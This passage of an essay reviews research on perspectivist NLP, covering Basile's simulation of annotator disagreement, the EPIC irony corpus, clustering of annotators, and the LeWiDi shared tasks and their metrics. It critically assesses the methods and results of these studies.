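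For practical use, Akhtar and his supervisors suggested either the model trained on labels from the targets of hate speech, to give them a voice, or the inclusive model, which they said gives all perspectives an equal voice. But the inclusive model flags a tweet if either group would flag it, so the view that a tweet is acceptable prevails only when both groups share it. This is a choice about whose errors matter more, and a moderator might have good reasons to make it, since a missed threat can do more harm than a false alarm.

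### Basile's simulation

Both studies tested models of separate perspectives against a single set of majority labels, which the team itself called unfair. Basile had taken up this problem alone the year before the Brexit paper, in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (Basile, 2020). He called a task subjective if the answers depend on the people judging and not only on what they judge. He argued that for such tasks, differing opinions should count equally, and researchers should publish every annotator's labels and test systems against them.

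He illustrated the argument with ten simulated annotators, divided equally between two backgrounds, who labelled 1,000 items as 0 or 1. He varied two settings from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1:

- **Difficulty** controlled how likely an annotator was to give a wrong label.
- **Subjectivity** was the chance that the label for an item depended on the annotator's background.

Each item had 100 features for predicting the labels. Basile added 20% random noise to them, so the expected accuracy was about 80% even with both settings at zero. He ran each of the 25 combinations ten times and compared two methods. In the conventional method, he combined each item's ten labels by majority vote, then trained and tested a classifier on the result. In the alternative, he trained and tested a separate classifier for each annotator and averaged the ten accuracy scores.

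With majority labels, accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but the relationship weakened as the task became more subjective, so accuracy no longer clearly indicated how difficult the task was. With separate classifiers, the relationship stayed much clearer. Basile presented the results as plots without summary statistics, and concluded that all the annotators' opinions matter for a fair evaluation.

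The design makes this outcome likely. With two equal groups and no mistakes, an item on which the groups disagree gets five votes for each label, so its majority label is arbitrary. A vote is less erratic when one group is larger, but it then ignores the smaller group. The simulation also avoids the hardest practical problem, which is that nobody knows which labels in a real dataset are mistakes and which are opinions. Basile decided this in advance. A separate classifier also needs many labels from each annotator, but crowdsourcing, as Basile noted, often provides only a few per person. He offered the simulation as an illustration, not as proof that the method works in practice. A longer version, *It’s the End of the Gold Standard as We Know It* (Basile 2021), adds an experiment on real data about explaining a hate speech detector's decisions.

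### From two groups to many

The team soon moved beyond two groups of annotators. Fell, Akhtar and Basile (2021), in *Mining Annotator Perspectives from Hate Speech Corpora*, looked for perspectives among annotators with unknown backgrounds and found some who were especially sensitive to xenophobia, islamophobia or homophobia. Akhtar's thesis used automatic clustering to form more than two groups without trying every possible division.

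Another approach, without groups, is to train models on soft labels, which record how the annotators' votes were distributed. Madeddu, Frenda and colleagues (2023), including Patti and Basile, did this with an Italian hate speech dataset. Their models scored better on cross-entropy than ones trained on a single label per text. Cross-entropy depends on the probabilities a model assigns, not just on its final choice.

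Researchers still use the Brexit tweets, for instance in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026). Broader evidence that annotators' backgrounds matter now comes from *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which tests whether their characteristics explain polarized labels for toxicity and hate speech better than chance would. It links polarization to ethnicity in all but one dataset, and to gender in two. Small numbers of annotators remain a problem, and the study had to leave out some groups because no polarized text had more than one annotator from them.

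Basile returned to HurtLex in 2026 with Samuele D'Avenia, Eliana Di Palma and Marta Marchiori Manerba. Their study, *HurtLens*, combines four disaggregated datasets and marks the HurtLex words in each text. It uses mixed-effects regression, which can estimate the general effect of a characteristic such as gender while allowing for differences between individual annotators or texts. Ratings depended on the annotators' social characteristics, particularly in combination, and on the type of offensive word. Groups also differed in which types they were sensitive to. These results are compatible with PERSEID, where age and gender helped little, because groups can differ on average while their members vary widely.

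The list of accepted papers for the 2026 NLPerspectives workshop includes HurtLens and a paper by Basile alone, "A Measure of Systematic Disagreement".

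## The case for keeping disagreement: work with Cabitza, Frenda and others

The hate speech experiments were possible only because the team knew which annotator had given which label. Most datasets omit this information. Basile and others wrote the Perspectivist Data Manifesto, an online call to action that existed by 2021, to persuade researchers to include it. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a survey that Basile co-wrote, lists three requests from the manifesto. Researchers should avoid publishing language data with aggregated labels alone, recommend perspectivist methods to colleagues and in footnotes to their papers, and send in links to relevant studies and disaggregated datasets. A team that has already collected five answers per tweet can publish them all with almost no extra work, and can still include a majority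 label.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

Basile developed the argument with Federico Cabitza, who teaches human-computer interaction and decision support at the University of Milano-Bicocca and has worked with hospitals since 2016. Their paper, *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, has two versions, one by Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) and one by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023). "Ground truthing" means producing the labels that a program uses as correct answers.

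In weak perspectivism, researchers collect as many labels per object as they can but may then reduce them to one, usually by some form of majority vote. A meeting where experts discuss a case and settle on one answer also counts as weak perspectivism, as long as everyone could speak. Only strong perspectivism requires researchers to keep all the labels for training or testing.

The original definition of weak perspectivism is therefore less strict than later summaries suggest. Frenda and colleagues define it as collecting and analysing disaggregated labels. Under the original definition, a team could ask five people about the sour joke, publish only the label "hateful", and still be weakly perspectivist, though it would not be following the manifesto.

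The border between weak and strong perspectivism is also unclear. One simple method includes one copy of each training text for every label it received, so a tweet with a three-to-two vote appears three times with the label "hateful" and twice with the label "not hateful". The main text of the 2021 paper presents this as the easiest form of strong perspectivism, but a table in the paper classes it as weak.

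Even when annotators disagree, somebody usually has to make one decision. For example, a platform either removes a tweet or leaves it up. Cabitza and colleagues don't dispute that a single answer may be the most useful output, but they argue that collecting several labels still helps, because a large majority is more reliable than a narrow one.

The survey adds a distinction by Paul Röttger and colleagues that limits the scope of perspectivism. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a fixed rule, such as a platform's policy, and departures from it are errors. In descriptive annotation, which is where perspectivism belongs, they report their own views. A company enforcing a written policy can reasonably ask for uniform labels, though it may want descriptive ones when deciding what the policy should be.

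Most of the paper's recommendations are practical. Annotators should be able to choose several labels or "none of these", and should come from varied backgrounds. Researchers should record how confident annotators were, how they were recruited and paid, and what instructions they received. For yes-or-no questions, Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 annotators, so that a majority can be statistically significant. Five are too few because five people answering by coin toss would all agree one time in sixteen.

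Cabitza and colleagues admit three drawbacks. Extra annotators take time and money, especially if they are doctors. Standard learning methods are designed for one label per object. Without a single correct answer, it is harder to tell whether a program works. They also concede that the impact of some recommendations "must still be soundly evaluated".

### Disagreement among doctors

Cabitza's medical work supplied evidence of disagreement in a field where one might expect experts to agree. In a 2020 study by Cabitza and others, 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. Agreement was fairly high, at 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet no radiologist matched the majority on more than 89% of the images, so each rejected the diagnosis treated as correct on about 47 images or more. Basile and colleagues cite much lower agreement elsewhere, including 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian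 cancer.

These figures are a good reason to distrust a majority label, but they don't show that every diagnosis is a valid point of view. A later test may show whether a doctor who dissented about a tumour was right, but no test will settle whether the sour joke is hateful. The separate labels are therefore valuable mainly as a record of uncertainty in medicine and of opinion in work on hate speech.

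The 2021 version blurs the difference between difficulty and subjectivity, which Basile's simulation had kept apart. It places tasks on an "intersubjectivity spectrum" according to how far people agree, but people may disagree because a case is hard or because their values differ. Both versions of the paper list separating opinion from error as an open problem.

In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell, Barbara Plank, Massimo Poesio and colleagues (2021) name the annotator, the data and the context as sources of disagreement. Five people may differ over the joke because of who they are, its ambiguous wording or the circumstances in which they read it. The paper objects to the proposal that researchers should minimise disagreement and "fix" their datasets. It argues that several answers are often correct, and that even when only one is, frequent disagreement among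 annotators makes it hard to identify.

One objection to keeping every label is that it also preserves the mistakes of careless annotators. The best answer so far is to ask people to check their labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built this way, called VariErr NLI. Four annotators judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. They then assessed whether each label and its explanation were valid. A label that its own annotator no longer accepts is probably a mistake, while one the annotator still accepts is more likely to reflect a real difference in interpretation. The method is laborious, since the 500 items produced 1,933 explanations and 7,732 further judgements.

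### EPIC and the models of irony

Simona Frenda, then at Turin and the company aequa-tech, led the group's main attempt to test perspectivism on irony. In *EPIC*, Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues present the English Perspectivist Irony Corpus, which they built with Amazon staff and funding. It has 3,000 post-reply pairs, half from Twitter and half from Reddit, with 600 pairs from each of Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Paid annotators from the same five countries judged whether each reply was ironic. Each annotator saw about 200 pairs drawn from all five countries, and each pair received about five labels.

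The quality checks were light. The team recruited only people who had completed 99% of their earlier tasks on the platform, but each question had just a 1% chance of being an attention check, such as an instruction to answer "yes". Each person saw about two checks and had to get half of them right. Two of the 76 annotators failed, which left 74. Frenda and colleagues acknowledge that some random noise may remain.

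At least one annotator dissented on 2,010 of the 3,000 pairs. A majority vote labelled 649 replies ironic and 2,118 not ironic, with 233 ties. The team measured each annotator's agreement with the majority using Cohen's kappa, the same scale as the figures for doctors. The average was 0.493 for annotators who described themselves as White and 0.414 for those who described themselves as Asian (p = 0.026). For Irish and Indian annotators it was 0.500 and 0.413 (p = 0.062).

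This is moderate evidence that the majority label represents some groups less well. The team compared annotators along six characteristics, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that some p-value falls below 0.05 by chance. The gap between the groups is also small compared with the gap between either group and perfect agreement, so the majority label was a poor guide to what most individuals thought, whatever their background.

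Next, the team trained BERT, the language model from the hate speech experiments, separately on each group's labels. It tested each model on 553 pairs with the majority label of all annotators, and on other pairs with labels from the group whose labels the model had learned from. The last column shows confidence, the average difference between the probabilities that a model assigned to "ironic" and "not ironic".

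| Labels used for training | F1, everyone's majority | F1, own group | Confidence, everyone's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 0.681 | – | 0.509 |
| Women | 0.590 | 0.538 | 0.621 |
| Men | 0.620 | 0.613 | 0.582 |
| Boomers | 0.539 | 0.484 | 0.502 |
| Generation X | 0.516 | 0.483 | 0.603 |
| Generation Y | 0.611 | 0.574 | 0.255 |
| Generation Z | 0.574 | 0.601 | 0.367 |
| Australia | 0.497 | 0.435 | 0.748 |
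| United States | 0.516 | 0.461 | 0.580 |
| Ireland | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.319 |
| India | 0.466 | 0.432 | 0.666 |
| United Kingdom | 0.507 | 0.533 | 0.612 |

No model trained on one group's labels predicted the majority label better than the model trained on everyone's labels. Frenda and colleagues reasonably say that the majority label does not represent each group. But if the models had learned their groups' perspectives, they should have done better on their own groups' labels, and nine of the eleven did worse.

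One likely reason is that the group labels came from few people. With about five annotators per pair and five countries, a "British" label was often one British person's answer. The boomer labels came from only three people. A model trained on such labels learns individual quirks and mistakes along with anything the group shares, so the experiment doesn't rule out group perspectives.

Frenda and colleagues put more weight on confidence, and conclude that perspectivist models are generally more confident, as seven of the eleven were. But confidence is only useful if it goes with being right, and here it did not. The most confident model, the Australian one, had the second-lowest F1 score on the majority labels. The Generation Y model was the least confident, although it had the second-best F1 score of any group's model.

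The features of a text that influenced the models' predictions are a better sign of distinct perspectives. Frenda, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Anyone see the Irony here?*, found that models trained on labels from American or Australian annotators were more likely to classify a text as ironic if it expressed negative sentiment. Models trained on the youngest annotators' labels were particularly sensitive to words about immoral behaviour.

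The EPIC team's plan to add other languages led to MultiPICo, which Silvia Casola and colleagues described in 2024. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, it contains 18,778 pairs in nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Italian, with 94,342 labels from 506 annotators. It still averages about five labels per pair, well below the 12 that Basile and Cabitza recommended.

### Annotators who agree but have little else in common

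EPIC's groups came from the annotators' profiles. In *Hierarchical Clustering of Label-based Annotator Representations for Mining Perspectives*, Lo and Basile instead grouped the same 74 people using only the labels they assigned, then checked whether the groups matched gender, nationality or generation.

They clustered the annotators in two ways. The first method measured how much each pair agreed on the texts both had labelled, and produced five clusters. The second turned each person's labels into a long list of numbers, compressed it with kernel PCA, and produced four clusters. The table shows the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

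| Characteristic | Clusters from agreement | Clusters from kernel PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.030 | -0.001 |
| Nationality | -0.007 | 0.104 |
| Generation | -0.002 | -0.004 |

Only nationality under kernel PCA shows a link, which is modest and may partly be a side effect of the method. Kernel PCA treats two people as more alike if they gave the same answers on more texts. That number depends on how many texts both were given, and EPIC's software took nationality into account when it assigned texts.

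The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a perspective is the same as a demographic group. Lo and Basile accept this and connect it to a 2023 paper by Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues on the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. They argue that clustering avoids this problem because it can find shared opinions whatever their source.

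However, the clusters are weak evidence either way. Two annotators had only about ten texts in common on average, and 82 pairs had none. Agreement over ten texts depends heavily on chance, so the clustering could easily have missed a real link with nationality or age.

Lo and Basile also trained a model for each cluster and combined the models' predictions by voting. Over ten runs, the average macro-F1 was 0.619 with the agreement clusters and 0.589 with kernel PCA, compared with 0.585 for a model trained on majority labels. The baseline's standard deviation across runs was 0.055, which is larger than either gain. Combining several models often improves results by itself, and Lo and Basile did not compare their clusters with random groups of annotators. They conclude that modelling annotators' opinions is "necessary" for a subjective task like irony, but these results are too weak to support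 that.

Evidence from other teams supports a more limited role for demographics. Frenda and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and others in which African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and people from neither group differed significantly in how they labelled toxic comments. They also cite Kumar and others, who surveyed 17,280 US residents and improved the accuracy of existing toxicity classifiers by 86% on average by tuning them to individual differences. But a program needs examples of a person's earlier labels before it can adapt to that person.

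The survey covers 37 publications, chosen from 40. More than half of its datasets concern hate speech or other undesirable language, and according to its table, only 7 of 21 include information about the annotators. The team found many of the papers through the manifesto's call for contributions and the first NLPerspectives workshop, so the survey describes a community more than it measures how widespread the approach is. The team found very little work on evaluation, the problem Basile had raised in 2020 and 2021.

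### Competitions without a gold standard

The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared tasks are the main attempt to fill that gap. The 2021 edition used six existing datasets, including some of images, and drew few entries. The 2023 edition switched to subjective judgements about texts, such as whether they were misogynistic or offensive, and included the Brexit tweets. More than 130 groups registered, 30 submitted predictions and 13 wrote papers. The scoring was a compromise, since teams had to predict how the annotators' votes were distributed but also received F1 scores against a single label.

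Basile helped to organise the 2025 edition, which dropped the single label. Leonardelli and colleagues set two tasks on four datasets: MultiPICo, VariErr NLI, a corpus of sarcastic replies, and a new collection of paired questions. In Task A, a system predicts what share of the annotators chose each label. In Task B, it predicts which label each annotator chose. A system that correctly predicts three "yes" votes and two "no" votes succeeds at Task A but can still fail Task B by assigning the votes to the wrong people.

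The organisers also replaced cross-entropy, the measure on which the Turin group's soft-label models had done well, because earlier research had found it counterintuitive. One problem is that a perfect prediction and a badly wrong one can get the same score. If five annotators split three to two, a perfect prediction of 60% and 40% has a cross-entropy of 0.67, but so does a prediction of 51% for a label that all five chose. The Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between predicted and actual shares, is 0 in the first case and 0.98 in the second.

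For ratings on a scale, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move to match the real ones. Four people rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from -5 to 5, and answered -3, -1, 4 and 5. A system that puts everyone at 1, close to the average, is off by 3.25 points on average. One that puts half the people at -2 and half at 4 reflects the split between them and is off by only 0.75.

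Participation fell to 53 registrations, 15 teams that submitted predictions, and nine papers. Six teams attempted everything. The team PromotionGo had the top entry for Task A on MultiPICo. It used XLM-R, a multilingual model much smaller than current LLMs, and enlarged its training data with methods such as swapping words.

For Task B, two teams gave LLMs examples of each annotator's earlier answers, and one of them, DeMeVa, used ten per person. Another team, McMaster, added personal characteristics to a smaller model and found that nationality and ethnicity helped most, though it warned about relying on them. This finding is the most direct reply to the objection that demographics do not predict individual labels, because some characteristics do help on some datasets.

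### The NLPerspectives workshops

The 2025 competition took place alongside the fourth NLPerspectives workshop. Basile co-edited the proceedings of the first workshop, at the LREC conference in 2022, with Gavin Abercrombie, Sara Tonelli, Verena Rieser and Alexandra Uma. The second workshop, in 2023, included the clustering study and the analysis of what the irony models reacted to.

Amazon's support continued after EPIC. NLPerspectives' *4th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* acknowledges a donation from Amazon Science, and *5th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2026) credits a partnership between Amazon Science and the University of Turin.

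The fifth workshop met on 12 May 2026, again at LREC, with 18 accepted papers. Their subjects had spread well beyond offensive language to conflicting histories on Wikipedia, health literacy, community views of AI translation, and the political perspectives of LLMs. One paper examined what happens to annotators' subjectivity when an LLM labels the texts before they do.

Cabitza gave the keynote, in which he returned to medical experts. In the abstract that NLPerspectives published, he proposes recording each expert's diagnosis along with their confidence, their past accuracy and how hard the case seems. Before a system is introduced, he would also ask its future users which kinds of error they could tolerate and in which cases it would be better not to use AI at all.
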